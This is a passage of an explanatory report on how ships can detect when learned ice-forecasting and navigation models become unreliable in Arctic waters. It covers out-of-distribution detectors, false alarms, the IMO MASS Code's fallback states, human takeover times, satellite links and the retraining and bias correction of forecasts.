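Isaku and colleagues tested ODDIT on five simulated vessels: two cargo ships 160 and 175 metres long, a small uncrewed surface craft and two underwater vehicles. They disturbed each vessel for two minutes at a time. In some runs they added random errors to the vessel's measured position. In others they used rudder angles of 40 to 50 degrees instead of the normal 10 to 30, or raised the current from 0.5 to 0.65 metres per second.

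The table shows a ranking score and a false-alarm rate. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen disturbed state gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen normal one. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal states flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of disturbed ones.

| Disturbance and vessel | Ranking score | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Position errors, Remus 100 underwater vehicle | 99–100% | 1–3% |
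| Position errors, Mariner cargo ship | 94–97% | 8–17% |
| Abnormal rudder, Mariner, normal angle 30° | 91% | 35% |
| Abnormal rudder, container ship, normal angle 30° | 92% | 32% |
| Rudder at 50°, Remus 100 | 92% | 35% |
| Stronger current, three smaller vessels | over 99% | under 1% |

A detector can therefore have a ranking score above 90 per cent and still raise a false alarm on one in three normal states. The team attributes these false alarms to sharp but normal turns, which resemble disturbed ones. Neither measure uses ODDIT's actual threshold, so they don't show how many false alarms ODDIT would raise as configured.

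The results are best for current, but that test included neither cargo ship because their simulations didn't include currents. The team also counts current speed as a control setting. If the autoencoder received that value, it could have detected the change directly instead of from the vessel's motion.

Simpler detectors sometimes did as well as ODDIT or better. One that used the difference between the predicted and actual states matched ODDIT in the current tests and beat it when the Remus 100's rudder was disturbed. But it has to wait for the actual state, so it can't warn in advance.

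None of the tests involved ice or a real voyage. A ship at 12 knots covers about 370 metres in a minute, which may be enough warning for an officer to take over the steering, but choosing a different strait requires hours or days of warning. ODDIT monitors the vessel's motion and controls, so an outdated ice map wouldn't raise its score while the ship was still in open water. ODDIT needs little computing power; the team trained it on the CPU of an Apple M1 Pro, a laptop chip.

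### False alarms over a day at sea

A detector that checks its input once a minute makes 1,440 checks a day. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it raises

1,440 × 0.05 = 72 false alarms a day

or three an hour. At the 35 per cent rate in the table, it would raise about 500.

Most of a detector's alarms will be false if unfamiliar conditions are rare. Suppose they occur in one check out of 1,000, and the detector catches 95 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of familiar conditions. In ten days it makes 14,400 checks and raises about 14 correct alarms and 719 false ones, so only about 2 per cent of its alarms are correct.

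Developers can require several alarms in a row to reduce false alarms. If checks were independent, a detector with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would produce three false alarms in a row about once in 8,000 sets of three checks. But checks a minute apart are rarely independent. If the input is a daily ice map, all 1,440 checks that day use the same map and give the same result. Checking each new map once makes more sense, and produces a false alarm about every 20 days. False alarms are more frequent if the ship has many detectors. With ten independent detectors, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm per round of checks is 40 per cent.

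Crews already receive many alarms. Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* covers 40 million alarm events from 11 ships, including a cruise ship that averaged 105 alarms an hour. MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* reports that fewer than half of the ships met the recommended limit of under 30 an hour, and that overwhelmed crews silenced alarms without acknowledging them or bypassed the alarm circuits. Many of these alarms come from machinery, but MarineLink has also reported a peak of 74 an hour on the bridge, when officers needed to concentrate. In the International Maritime Pilots' Association's *Results of IMPA Survey on Bridge Alert Management* (2026), more than 60 per cent of respondents considered bridge alerts ineffective or worse in supporting the bridge team and the pilot. Three more alarms an hour would add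 little to the total, but officers would soon learn that nearly all of them were false.

An alarm can also correctly flag an unfamiliar input when the forecast is good. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who equate "out-of-distribution" with "unsafe", because a system can work safely in conditions it has never encountered. IceNet, for example, forecast the record-low sea ice of September 2012 far better than the alternatives did. *Beyond the record* (2026) evaluates learned weather ensembles on record-breaking extremes and challenges the claim that such models generally fail beyond past records. A crew that rejected every forecast made from unfamiliar inputs would therefore lose some good ones. Familiar inputs do not guarantee safety either. Hodge and colleagues note that a system that works correctly 99 per cent of the time can still cause serious hazards in the remaining 1 per cent.

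### When every input looks normal

In a concept shift, the same input leads to a different outcome. If the distribution of inputs stays the same, so that q(x) = p(x), then for any score and any threshold that depend only on those inputs

P(s(x) > τ) in use = P(s(x) > τ) in training

The detector raises alarms at its usual rate however wrong the forecasts have become, and a better score or a lower threshold won't help. Measuring disagreement within an ensemble won't help either. Ten versions of the earlier wind-only drift model would still give similar forecasts after the ice had thinned, because all ten learned the old ratio.

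A detector can use inputs that the forecast model doesn't. If the model uses only wind, developers could also give the detector the previous day's ice drift or an estimate of ice thickness. The detector would then flag the combination of light wind and fast-moving ice, as in the Mahalanobis example. This works only if the developers have guessed which variable matters and the ship or a shore office can measure it.

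Image detectors can also miss a change because, as Hodge and colleagues point out, two objects with different meanings may have similar texture or shape. Old ice and thick first-year ice can look alike in radar images, so a detector that compares image features might classify a scene of old ice as familiar even if the training data contained almost no old ice.

### When conditions change slowly

Hodge and colleagues recommend monitoring data over several time frames, because shifts can happen suddenly or build up over years. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues, for example, measured a gradual atmospheric shift that became clearer in years further from the 1980s.

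Suppose the average summer air temperature on a route rises each year by 0.05 of its day-to-day standard deviation, and a detector is initially set to flag the warmest 5 per cent of days. After 20 years, the average has risen by one standard deviation and the detector flags 26 per cent of days. The alarms are correct, but a crew that hears one about every four days will probably ignore them, including any caused by something new.

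If the developers instead reset the detector each year using the previous three summers, it flags only about 6 per cent of days. But if nobody has retrained the forecast model in those 20 years, this summer's conditions are still just as far from the model's training data. The detector now measures whether this summer resembles recent ones, not whether the model has learned from such summers.

One detector would compare each day's inputs with those from recent years and warn the crew of a sudden change, such as a faulty sensor or an unusual storm. A second would compare a whole season's inputs with the model's original training data and report to the developers, who can decide whether to retrain the model. They should change the second detector's reference data only when they retrain.

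### Checking forecasts against what happened

Comparing forecasts with later observations can reveal a concept shift, because it measures the outcome. The simplest check is to store each forecast and, once its date has passed, calculate its error and that of a persistence forecast for the same day. The ratio of the two errors helps to distinguish a failing model from difficult weather. Both errors usually rise if the ice has become harder to predict, but the model's error rises more if its relation between wind and drift is out of date.

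MET-AICE's three-day forecasts performed poorly in summer, which a score for the whole year would have hidden. Scoring recent forecasts separately by season and region would reveal the problem, if the scores covered enough days.

A crew can't fully check a ten-day forecast until the ten days have passed, but they can check its first day after one day. An early error may also help them correct the rest of the forecast. In *Taking a Second Look*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this by revising seven-day ice forecasts with observations from day 3 or day 5 that covered only 5 to 30 per cent of the map.

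Their simplest method finds the nearest observed square and applies its error to the surrounding squares, with less effect further away:

correction = (observed − forecast) × e^(−d/L)

Here d is the distance to the observed square and L sets how quickly the correction fades. For persistence forecasts, the best value of L was eight grid squares. If the forecast for day 3 showed 20 per cent ice in the observed square and the satellite measured 60 per cent, the method would add 24 percentage points to the day 7 forecast for a square four squares away.

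This rule reduced the average root-mean-square error across 96 test settings from 8.2 to 6.9 percentage points. ECHO-Delta, a version that adds a learned correction, reduced it to 6.2, and to 6.4 when observations covered only 5 per cent of the map. Near the ice edge, ECHO-Delta's error was still 12.5 points, compared with 15.6 before correction.

Distribution shift can also degrade learned corrections. When Zhang and colleagues arranged the observations in patterns more like those of real sensors, ECHO-Delta did worse than the simple rule in 36 of the 48 settings that started from a neural network's forecast. A more limited version, which learned only how far to spread each correction, was never worse than the simple rule. All the observations came from satellite records for 2014 to 2020. A ship's lookout sees only a narrow strip of sea, so the gains from a crew's own reports could be much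 smaller.

Forecasts for chosen routes tend to be too optimistic even when the model is unbiased over the whole map, an effect called the optimiser's curse. If a CUSUM that checks forecasts along the ship's track is set up with errors from the whole map, it could therefore raise an alarm when nothing has changed. Developers should set its allowance using errors from earlier planned routes.

A second model can help detect unfamiliar inputs before any outcome is known. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida and Fernández-Torres (2025) made ensembles by slightly changing the starting conditions of learned weather models. The choice of model affected the ensembles' performance more than the method of changing the starting conditions did. This suggests that a different model may add more information than another run of the same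 one, although the study didn't test methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Two learned models trained on the same reanalysis may share a bias towards the past climate, so their forecasts can agree and still be too cold. A physics-based model is a more independent check, but a faulty satellite map can cause errors in its forecast too. When two models disagree, the crew can't tell from the disagreement alone which one is wrong.

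The comparison also has to cover whatever determines if the ship can pass, such as ice type. Where the ice services in Alkaee Taleghan and Barrett's data agreed on the total concentration of ice, their charts still gave incompatible ice types for 58 per cent of pixels. Two sources can therefore agree that ice covers 80 per cent of an area but differ on whether the ship can get through.

### Which checks work with a poor satellite link

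A full radar image can be several hundred megabytes. At 2,400 bits a second, a very slow satellite link, 300 megabytes would take more than 11 days to arrive. An ice map covering 1,000 by 500 km in 6.25-kilometre squares has 12,800 values and, at one byte each, would arrive in about 43 seconds. A shore office can therefore run the detectors that need full images and send the ship a small map with a score for each area.

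| Check | What the ship needs | When it can warn | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the latest map or forecast | Its date and time | At once | Fresh but wrong data |
| Reconstruction error or distance | The input data, or a score from shore | Before the crew uses the forecast | Concept shift |
| Ensemble or second model | Several forecasts, or their spread | Before the crew uses the forecast | Errors that the models share |
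| Forecast against outcome | Stored forecasts and later observations | After hours or days | Changes since the last observation |
| Ship's motion or speed | Its own sensors | Within seconds or minutes | Ice still ahead |

If the link fails, the crew can still compare stored forecasts with the wind, air temperature and ice around the ship, and the ship's predicted speed with its actual speed. These checks can show that a forecast has already gone wrong nearby, but not whether it is right about a strait two days ahead. The software also has to treat missing data as a warning, because a detector that has received no new map might otherwise report no alarm.

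The published evidence doesn't show that merchant ships carry detectors for unfamiliar model inputs. ODDIT has run alongside simulated vessels, and Zhang and colleagues tested their corrections on past satellite data. Ships do carry many other alarms, and 67 per cent of respondents in the pilots' survey named navigation equipment, radar and AIS as the main sources of bridge alerts. These alerts can warn of a lost signal or a nearby ship, but they aren't designed to detect when an ice forecasting model is working outside its training data.

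## What the ship does when its models can no longer be trusted

An alarm about an unfamiliar input is useful only if the ship has something safer to do. When the crew steers and chooses the route, the officer on watch decides how to respond. When software does either, its designers have to plan much of the response before the voyage, and the MASS Code gives them a framework for doing so.

### From normal operation to a contingency plan

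The Code, annexed to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), covers cargo ships on which software or a remote operator does work that the crew on board would otherwise do. Adding automation doesn't by itself bring a ship under the Code, so an ice forecast that only advises the master probably wouldn't either. The boundary is unclear, though, because the Code's definition of a "control action" includes analysing information as well as steering. The flag state, the country where the ship is registered, decides whether the Code applies.

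Under the Code, the limits for the ship as a whole are called its operational envelope, which includes where it may sail, in what weather, with what satellite coverage, and which tasks people and software perform. Each automated function also has its own limits, called its operational design domain.

Suppose a ship has an automated route planner that relies on an ice forecast. The ship's envelope also allows officers to plan the route by hand when they can see the ice. The ship is in normal operation as long as the forecast works and conditions stay within the limits. If a detector flags the forecast as unreliable, the route planner has left its design domain. The ship is still within its envelope because the officers can take over the planning, and the Code calls this a degraded state.

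Next, fog hides the floes from the officers and the cameras. The ship as a whole has now left its envelope and should enter a fallback state, such as holding its position in a patch of open water. If the wind then closes the ice around the ship and carries the ship along, it is no longer holding its position, and the crew should activate a contingency plan, for example by calling an icebreaker and preparing for an emergency.

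IMO leaves the choice of fallback states to designers, who must assess the risk of each one and show that it keeps the situation from getting worse. Stopping and waiting is therefore not acceptable by default. For a ship in ice, the designers would have to show that stopping doesn't create an intolerable risk. They must also define a testable way for the ship to enter and leave each state. Depending on the risk, the ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at all times. A record attached to the ship's certificate lists the fallback states, the conditions for entering them and any order of preference.

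Under the Code, an autonomous system also "should be able to detect whether its current state of operation meets the ODD" (operational design domain). This is easy to check for wind speed or position, but a model can be wrong even when the ship is within all such limits. The wind-only drift model, for example, goes wrong in ordinary winds once the ice has thinned. To catch that failure, designers would have to include ice thickness, or similarity to the training data, in the design domain. The Code calls for an explicit and well-defined domain for all software but doesn't mention training data.

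The crew and any remote operators should receive an alert when the ship enters or needs to enter a fallback state, when it cannot reach one, and when a critical system has left or is about to leave its design domain. The master should have access to the alerts at all times. Where practicable, each situation should raise only one alert, with enough information to show the likely consequences. This matters on ships that already raise dozens of alarms an hour. A bad ice map could set off separate detectors for the map, the forecast and the route, and designers would have to combine their alerts into one message.

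IMO also asks for logs that could improve the accident record. They must be detailed enough to reconstruct automated decisions, and operators must keep them for at least 30 days and give them to investigators on request. After the events of November 2021, such logs would have shown whether any ship's software had helped to choose its route. But the trouble lasted about two months, so an operator that kept logs for only 30 days might no longer have had the record of the decision that took a ship into the ice, unless someone had saved it.

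### Voluntary rules beside binding ones

The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary for at least two years (IMO, 2026), though the planned schedule would keep it voluntary for five and a half. Work on a mandatory version is due to continue in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032 (Cyprus Mail, *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code*, 2026). The 2032 date could change, because the committee's road map includes a review of whether the mandatory text is mature enough.

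Until then, an "experience-building phase" is meant to show how the voluntary Code works in practice. The committee planned to re-establish a working group at its December 2026 session to design this phase, according to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*. So when the Code took effect, it was still undecided what data governments would collect and whether any would come from ships in ice.

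MarineLink also notes that autonomous ships must comply with SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, and with IMO's other mandatory instruments. The safety part of the Polar Code has been binding under SOLAS since 2017, so it applies to a ship in Arctic waters whether or not the flag state uses the MASS Code. The MASS Code does not mention the Polar Code or sea ice. Its examples of environmental limits include wind, sea state, visibility, water depth and current.

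Under the Polar Code, a ship must carry a manual that sets out its capabilities and limits in polar waters. The manual includes procedures for conditions that exceed those limits and, for ice-strengthened ships, for long entrapment in ice. The operational envelope has to agree with the manual. If it allowed denser ice, the software could treat a passage as normal operation while the ship was breaking a binding rule.

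The Polar Code also requires masters and officers to have special training for work in ice. Under the MASS Code, remote operators should meet at least the standards of the international convention on seafarers' training. Together, these rules suggest that a master who commands a ship in ice from shore should have polar training too. But IMO acknowledges that its older rules assume a minimum crew is on board, so a flag state would have to decide how they apply to a master ashore.

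### A simpler controller and a safe place to go

The MASS Code describes the states a ship may pass through but not how its software should switch between them. Control engineers have a method for this, which uses a monitor to check whether the learned model is still reliable and a simpler controller that can run the vehicle without that model. The program repeatedly tests whether the simpler controller could still bring the vehicle to safety.

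Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, developed a version for vehicles that rely on learned camera models. In model predictive control (MPC), a program plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. One of their examples is a delivery drone that uses a neural network to detect obstacles. If the network fails, the drone should land, but landing straight down might put it in a tree or on a road. The paper criticises earlier designs for assuming that a fallback, such as a handover to a human, is always safe.

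Let x be the state of the vehicle, such as its position and speed, and let g(x) be the measurements that stay accurate when the network fails. Let π be a simple rule that turns those measurements into control commands, w a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and f the function that gives the vehicle's next state. A set of states R is a recovery set if

f(x, π(g(x)), w) ∈ R for every x in R and every possible w

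Once the vehicle is in the recovery set R, a simple rule keeps it there as long as disturbances stay within known bounds. For example, a drone sitting on the ground with its motors off is in a recovery set.

At each step, the program makes a normal plan and a fallback plan. The fallback plan must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, using only g(x). The program changes the normal plan only as much as needed to keep a fallback plan available. If the monitor raises an alarm, the drone can follow the fallback plan to a safe place.

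Developers also have to choose how large an error in the network's output the vehicle should tolerate. The more error they allow, the more cautiously the vehicle has to move at all times, but a lower limit makes it switch to the fallback more often. Sinha and colleagues set the alarm threshold by applying a statistical technique called conformal prediction to trial runs in the new conditions. This guarantees, with a probability they choose, that the vehicle stays within its safety limits for a whole run. The trials must include some failures, but they require far fewer examples than retraining the network would.

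Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network trained on clear mornings estimated the aircraft's position from camera images. When rain began after 20 seconds, the estimates immediately got worse, and all 20 simulated aircraft ran off the runway without the method. They report that using the method let them guarantee safety with few false alarms. For a ship, the guarantee would depend on later voyages resembling the trial voyages. If the ice changes again after the trials, the monitor's threshold may be out of date too.

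### Keeping a way out of the ice

Ice makes it hard to find a recovery set. Unlike a drone on the ground, a ship that stops among floes keeps moving with the wind and current, and the ice may close around it, so it is safe only for a limited time. A port, an anchorage that drifting ice can't enter, or open water far from the ice edge comes closer to a recovery set.

A program can still test whether the ship could reach such a place. Suppose a ship enters a belt of ice at 6 knots and can return to open water the way it came. At the earliest, ice could block the way back 10 hours after the ship entered. Noticing an alarm, deciding and turning the ship take 1 hour. If the alarm comes after t hours and the ship returns at the same speed, it gets out in time if

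t + 1 + t ≤ 10

This gives a limit of 4.5 hours, or 27 nautical miles into the ice. If the ship can make only 4 knots on the way back, the return takes 1.5 times as long as the trip in, and the limit falls to 3.6 hours, or about 22 nautical miles. Slow detection also uses up part of this time. At 6 knots both ways, if a bad forecast takes two hours to detect, the alarm comes in time for the ship to turn back only if the forecast fails in the first 2.5 hours.

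The 10 hours must not come from the forecast that the monitor is checking. If they did, the evidence that the ship can do without the model would depend on that same model, which the program may soon reject. A safer limit would use the measured wind and the fastest ice drift on record in that area. This limit is strict, and many passages through ice are longer than 27 nautical miles. On those passages, the ship needs a refuge ahead or an icebreaker nearby, or the owner has to accept a stretch with no proven way out.

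### A vision-language model for the time before takeover

*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025), a later study that Sinha and Pavone also worked on, examines the time between an alert and a human takeover. The study used vision-language models, which are trained on large collections of images and text and can answer questions about a picture. Ordinary collision-avoidance programs work mainly with the positions and movements of objects. They don't recognise that a certain flag means divers are in the water, or that a burning boat calls for more distance than other boats.

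In the team's system, Semantic Lookout, a small, fast monitor compares the camera image with earlier experience and raises an alert if the image is unusual. A second network marks the water in the image, and a program draws several short, numbered paths across it. The vision-language model picks one of these paths or has the vessel hold its position. The model can't create a path or change the voyage plan, and the operator can take control with a joystick at any time.

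Christensen and colleagues tested the system on 40 harbour scenes. For each scene, they took the majority of three answers as the system's choice and compared it with the manoeuvres that people had judged acceptable or best. They also compared the system with simple rules that don't depend on the meaning of a scene, such as holding position, keeping course or steering to starboard. The vision-language model did better than these rules, and in scenes with a fire it increased the vessel's distance from the fire. Models that answered in less than 10 seconds were nearly as good at scene understanding as slower ones. In one run in a real harbour, the whole sequence worked, from the alert to the operator's takeover.

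Forty scenes are too few to show that the system is safe. Even if it had made no dangerous choice in 40 independent scenes, its true rate of dangerous choices could still be about 7 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). The system's speed is less of a concern in ice, since a ship at 8 knots covers about 40 metres in 10 seconds. A bigger problem is that the paths have to cross water, and among dense floes there may be no clear path to draw. The only option left would be to hold the ship's position. The test vessel could do that with thrusters that turn in any direction, but most cargo ships have none. The system also relies on a camera alone, which is a handicap in the dark.

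The team designed the system around a draft of the MASS Code, which required that people be able to override the navigation system "at all times". In the adopted version, they should be able to do so immediately, from any place that can control navigation. The adopted version also requires the master to approve any change to the voyage plan. A manoeuvre lasting a few seconds or minutes may not count as a change, but a retreat of several hours probably would. A master who wants the software to be able to turn the ship back by itself would therefore do well to approve the route back before the ship enters the ice.

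### Among floes with an unreliable forecast

In this hypothetical example, a cargo ship is sailing at 8 knots, 30 nautical miles inside the ice edge, with no icebreaker escort. Floes cover about half the sea around it, and night is falling. A wind of 15 metres per second is blowing towards a shoal 12 nautical miles away. The ice has been drifting twice as fast as forecast, so a detector flags the forecast as unreliable. The nearest icebreaker is 300 nautical miles away and can travel at 12 knots.

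| Response | What it depends on | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Enough speed to steer | More hours in the ice |
| Stop | Room to drift | Becoming beset and drifting onto the shoal |
| Retrace the track | The way back still being open | Closed ice, and damage while turning |
| Wait for an icebreaker | One being free and close enough | Drifting for longer than the sea room allows |
| Hand over to the crew | Skilled people with time to understand the situation | A late or wrong decision |

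Slowing down is the easiest response to reverse. The ship's collision energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so at 4 knots it hits a floe with a quarter of the energy it would have at 8. The lookout also has twice as long to spot the floe. But the ship needs 7.5 hours instead of 3.75 to cover 30 nautical miles, and in that time ice drifting at 2 per cent of the wind speed would move about 8 km. The ship needs some speed to steer, especially in a strong wind like the one the *PanStar Acro* met in the Laptev Sea.

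Stopping worked for the *PanStar Acro* off Wrangel Island, where the ice was scattered. In the example, it could be the worst choice, because a beset ship would drift with the ice towards the shoal. It would reach the shoal in about 21 hours if the ice moved at 2 per cent of the wind speed, or in 6 hours at 2 knots, a speed that Mironov and colleagues report for ice in narrow straits.

Under the Code, the software or a remote operator should be able to drop the anchor when the ship is in a fallback state. An anchor can hold a ship against wind and current, but a large field of drifting ice may drag the anchor or break its chain. In loose ice, the crew may be able to hold the ship in place with the engine, but the engine may not be enough once ice presses on the hull from all sides.

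The advantage of retracing the track is that the crew have already seen the ice along it. In effect, they are relying on a persistence forecast, which gets older the further back they go. The ship passed the nearest ice only minutes ago, but it crossed the ice edge 3.75 hours ago. If it returns at 4 knots, it will reach the edge more than 11 hours after first crossing it, and the ice there may have moved 12 km. A program that follows the old positions exactly could steer into floes that have drifted onto the track, so it should use the track only as a general direction and look for open water along it. The ship also has to turn round, which takes space and can push the rudder and propeller against the ice.

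Whether the ship can wait for an icebreaker depends on how much room it has to drift. Let L be the distance to the shoal, u the fastest plausible drift and T the time until help arrives. Waiting is safe only if

L > u × T

The icebreaker needs 25 hours to reach the ship, which has 12 nautical miles of sea room. In that time the ship would drift 50 nautical miles at 2 knots, and almost 15 even at the slower, wind-driven speed. If other ships need the icebreaker too, as in November 2021, the wait could be much longer than the sailing time.

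In this example, the software should slow the ship and alert the officers straight away. The crew should ask for an icebreaker immediately, because they can cancel the request if the alarm is false. They can then use radar and lookouts to judge whether the way back is open, and turn around while it is. If it isn't, they should look for the loosest ice that leads away from the shoal. Stopping makes sense only if they can keep the ship from drifting.

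Stopping until daylight might be the best response when the ship has 100 nautical miles of sea room and an icebreaker is three hours away. It may not be the best response elsewhere on the route, so a single fallback state for the whole voyage would be a poor design. IMO's form for the ship's record allows fallback states to differ between phases of a voyage, so designers could set one for each stretch of the route.

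### How long a human takeover takes

Handing control to the crew doesn't in itself move the ship out of danger. Under the Code, people should have "ample time and sufficient information" to take control, but it doesn't specify how many seconds or minutes they need.

Christensen and colleagues review the evidence from ships and simulators. In the first experiments on highly automated inland vessels, Shyshova and colleagues (2024) found that a takeover can be expected to last more than 20 seconds even in simplified situations. A survey on conventional merchant ships by Wróbel and colleagues (2025) suggests that a person may need minutes to reach the controls and understand the situation. Respondents also estimated that several minutes are available in hazardous situations, with wide variation.

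At 8 knots, the ship in the example travels about 80 metres in 20 seconds and 1.2 km in five minutes. An alert about the ice forecast may leave hours to wake the master and discuss the route, while one about a floe 300 metres ahead leaves just over a minute. ODDIT, the detector that predicts a vessel's motion one minute ahead, could help an officer who is already watching the ice, but its warning would come too late for one who has to walk to the bridge. A lookout system therefore needs to be able to respond safely without an officer for the first few minutes.

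None of these takeover results, as Christensen and colleagues describe them, comes from navigation in ice. Taking over in ice is likely to be slower, because the person also has to judge which floes are hard and how the ice has moved in recent hours. In darkness, they may not be able to see this from the bridge. Developers could show the person taking over a short record of the ice and the ship's speed, and use a simulator to measure how much time this saves.

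A remote operator may also be responsible for several ships. In a controlled study by Veitch and colleagues (2024), operators performed worse when supervising three vessels than when supervising one. Their performance also depended on whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond, and it was worse without decision support. Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration of one person supervising several vessels acceptably in realistic conditions.

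Supervising several ships is harder in ice because one change in the weather can affect all of them. An operator with three ships in the same sea could receive three serious alerts at once, and an operations centre staffed for one emergency at a time would not have enough people to respond. Under the Code, operators should be able to pass a particular ship's alerts to a colleague, but this helps only if a colleague is free.

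### Keeping the skill to take over

The first officer of the *PanStar Acro* already knew polar waters. Automation could make such officers harder to find, because people learn to handle ice by doing it.

Suppose a ship spends 400 hours in ice each season and software handles 95 per cent of them. The officers handle the remaining 20 hours, and if three of them share the work equally, each gets less than seven. Those hours would tend to be the hardest, since the software hands over when conditions are unusual.

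This loss of practice is an inference, because the takeover studies cover the takeover itself and not how skill changes over several seasons. The Code could add to the problem. Seafarers have to renew their certificates and can use time at sea to do so, and the Code allows a flag state to accept remote work in an operations centre as equivalent. An operator could therefore supervise ships for several easy summers and renew a certificate without having steered one through ice. Owners could reduce the risk by having officers steer by hand in moderate ice and by training remote operators in ice simulators.

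### Weak links at high latitudes

A remote operator can take over only if the satellite link works. Many communications satellites orbit above the equator, at a height where they keep pace with the Earth's rotation, and they appear lower in the sky the further north a ship sails. For a satellite on the same longitude as the ship, the angle ε above the horizon at latitude φ is given by

tan ε = (cos φ − 0.151) / sin φ

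At 70 degrees north, a geostationary satellite is about 11 degrees above the horizon. In the Vilkitsky Strait, at about 78 degrees, it is only 3 degrees above the horizon, so land or the ship's own superstructure can block it. North of about 81 degrees it is below the horizon. Satellites in polar orbits don't have this limit, but their links can still be slow or fail. At 2,400 bits a second, a 100-kilobyte camera image takes more than five minutes to arrive. At 8 knots, the ship would travel about 1.4 km in that time, so a remote operator would be looking at ice that the ship had already passed.

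Under the Code, the operational envelope should include satellite coverage, and the ship should monitor the quality of its link and enter a fallback state if necessary when the link fails. But if the fallback is to stop, a routine loss of signal could leave the ship trapped in ice. Designers could let the ship continue on an approved route through short interruptions and stop only where it has room to drift. They must also ensure that the fallback controller works with the ship's own sensors, since it may have to act while nobody ashore can see or steer the ship.

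Officers on board can still act when the link to shore fails. If a ship that follows the Code carries any crew, its master should be on board rather than ashore.

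## Retraining and building models that tolerate change

When a model no longer matches ice conditions, its developers can retrain it on newer data, but they have to decide how many past years to keep. Recent years resemble the coming season more closely, but a few unusual seasons can skew a short record, and it may include no severe ice.

### How many past years to keep

Suppose developers predict next September's ice extent from the mean of the last n Septembers. The extent falls along a straight line by b a year, and each year departs from the line by a random amount with standard deviation s. The mean describes the middle of the n years, which lies (n + 1)/2 years before the September they want to predict, so the trend makes the prediction wrong by b(n + 1)/2. Averaging reduces the variance of the random departures to s²/n. The expected squared error is therefore

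s²/n + (b(n + 1)/2)²

Next year's own random departure adds s², whatever n is.

The table uses illustrative values of 0.5 million square kilometres for s and 0.08 million square kilometres a year for b. Errors are in (million km²)².

| Years averaged | Error from random departures | Error from the trend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 1.54 | 1.55 |

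With these values, four years is the best choice. A 30-year mean would be 1.24 million square kilometres too high on average, because it includes Septembers with much more ice. If the trend were slower, a longer record would be better. About ten years would be best if the extent fell by only 0.02 million square kilometres a year, and with no trend developers should keep every year. Thoman found no significant trend in the summer minimum since 2007, so developers could use that whole period for September extent alone. But the ice has kept thinning, so a drift model that lacks thickness as an input may need a shorter record.

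A short record can miss rare conditions. If each year independently has a one-in-ten chance of severe ice, the chance that n years contain none is 0.9ⁿ, which is 66 per cent for four years, 35 per cent for ten and 4 per cent for thirty. The Northern Sea Route, for example, went five years in a row without leftover summer ice before the freeze-up of 2021.

The calculation applies to a quantity whose average changes. A relation, such as how far a given wind moves ice of a given thickness, may hold for decades, and developers can estimate it from old data if the model has the right inputs. They can also keep every year and give recent years more weight. If each year gets 10 per cent less weight than the year after it, a year from three decades ago gets only 4 per cent of the latest year's weight. Developers could exempt severe years from this discount, but the model would then overestimate how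 often severe ice now occurs.

### Predicting departures from a trend

Instead of discarding old years, developers can fit a straight line through them and extend it by one year. Under the same assumptions, the expected squared error is

s²(4n + 2) / (n(n − 1))

Fitting a straight line to 30 years of data gives an error of 0.04, compared with 1.55 for the mean. With four years of data, the line's error is 0.38, which is worse than the mean's 0.10, because four noisy points don't determine a slope well. A learned model can then use recent ice and weather to predict only the departure from the line, and add the line back afterwards. IceNet uses the trend more loosely, as one of its inputs.

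Extrapolating a straight-line trend goes wrong when the trend changes. Suppose summer ice extent declines by 0.08 million square kilometres a year for 15 years and then stays level for another 15. A line fitted to all 30 years predicts about 0.3 million square kilometres too little ice for the next year, while the mean of the last ten years is right on average. The real record of summer extent has a similar shape.

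The size of departures from the trend may also change. A warm spell can remove more ice when the ice is thin, so a model trained on thick-ice years could underestimate departures now. Removing the trend corrects the average but not this change in how the ice responds.

### Correcting forecasts when the bias changes

Forecasters can also leave a model unchanged and correct its output. They run it on past dates, compare these hindcasts with what happened, and subtract the average difference, or bias, from new forecasts. This works only if the bias stays about the same.

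In *Verification and calibration of sea ice forecasts in a changing climate*, Tietsche and Befort of ECMWF took sea ice forecasts for 2017 to 2023 from SEAS5, the centre's seasonal model, and corrected them for the model's biases in 1993 to 2016, the standard hindcast period of the Copernicus Climate Change Service. Using the integrated ice edge error to score the results, they found that this correction can make the forecasts worse. They conclude that forecasters need to use more recent hindcasts or correct for the trend.

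A correction can make a forecast worse. Suppose that in the old period a model showed 20 percentage points too little ice in the squares where the ice edge then lay. The edge has since retreated, and those squares are now open water. The model correctly forecasts no ice there, but the correction adds 20 points. This puts the squares above the 15 per cent threshold, so the corrected map wrongly shows ice. The squares where the edge lies now may get no correction at all.

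A trend correction assumes that the bias changes at a steady rate instead of staying constant. Suppose the bias in some square averaged −10 points over 1993 to 2016 and rose by 1 point a year. The middle of that period is about 15.5 years before 2020, so the bias would be +5.5 points by 2020. Subtracting the old average would increase the error from 5.5 points to 15.5. Subtracting the trend line's value for 2020 would remove the bias if it kept rising at the same rate.

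Using only a few recent years is less risky for correcting a physics-based forecast than for training a model. The estimated bias is noisier, but the physics-based model can still compute how ice forms in conditions that those years did not include. Tietsche and Befort took an ECMWF forecast that started on 7 October 2021, 18 days before ships began to get stuck on the Northern Sea Route, and removed the average bias of the previous five years. The corrected forecast showed an earlier freeze-up than usual where the ice later trapped the ships, and they argue that it could have given an early warning. They chose this case in hindsight, so it doesn't show how often such forecasts would give false warnings.

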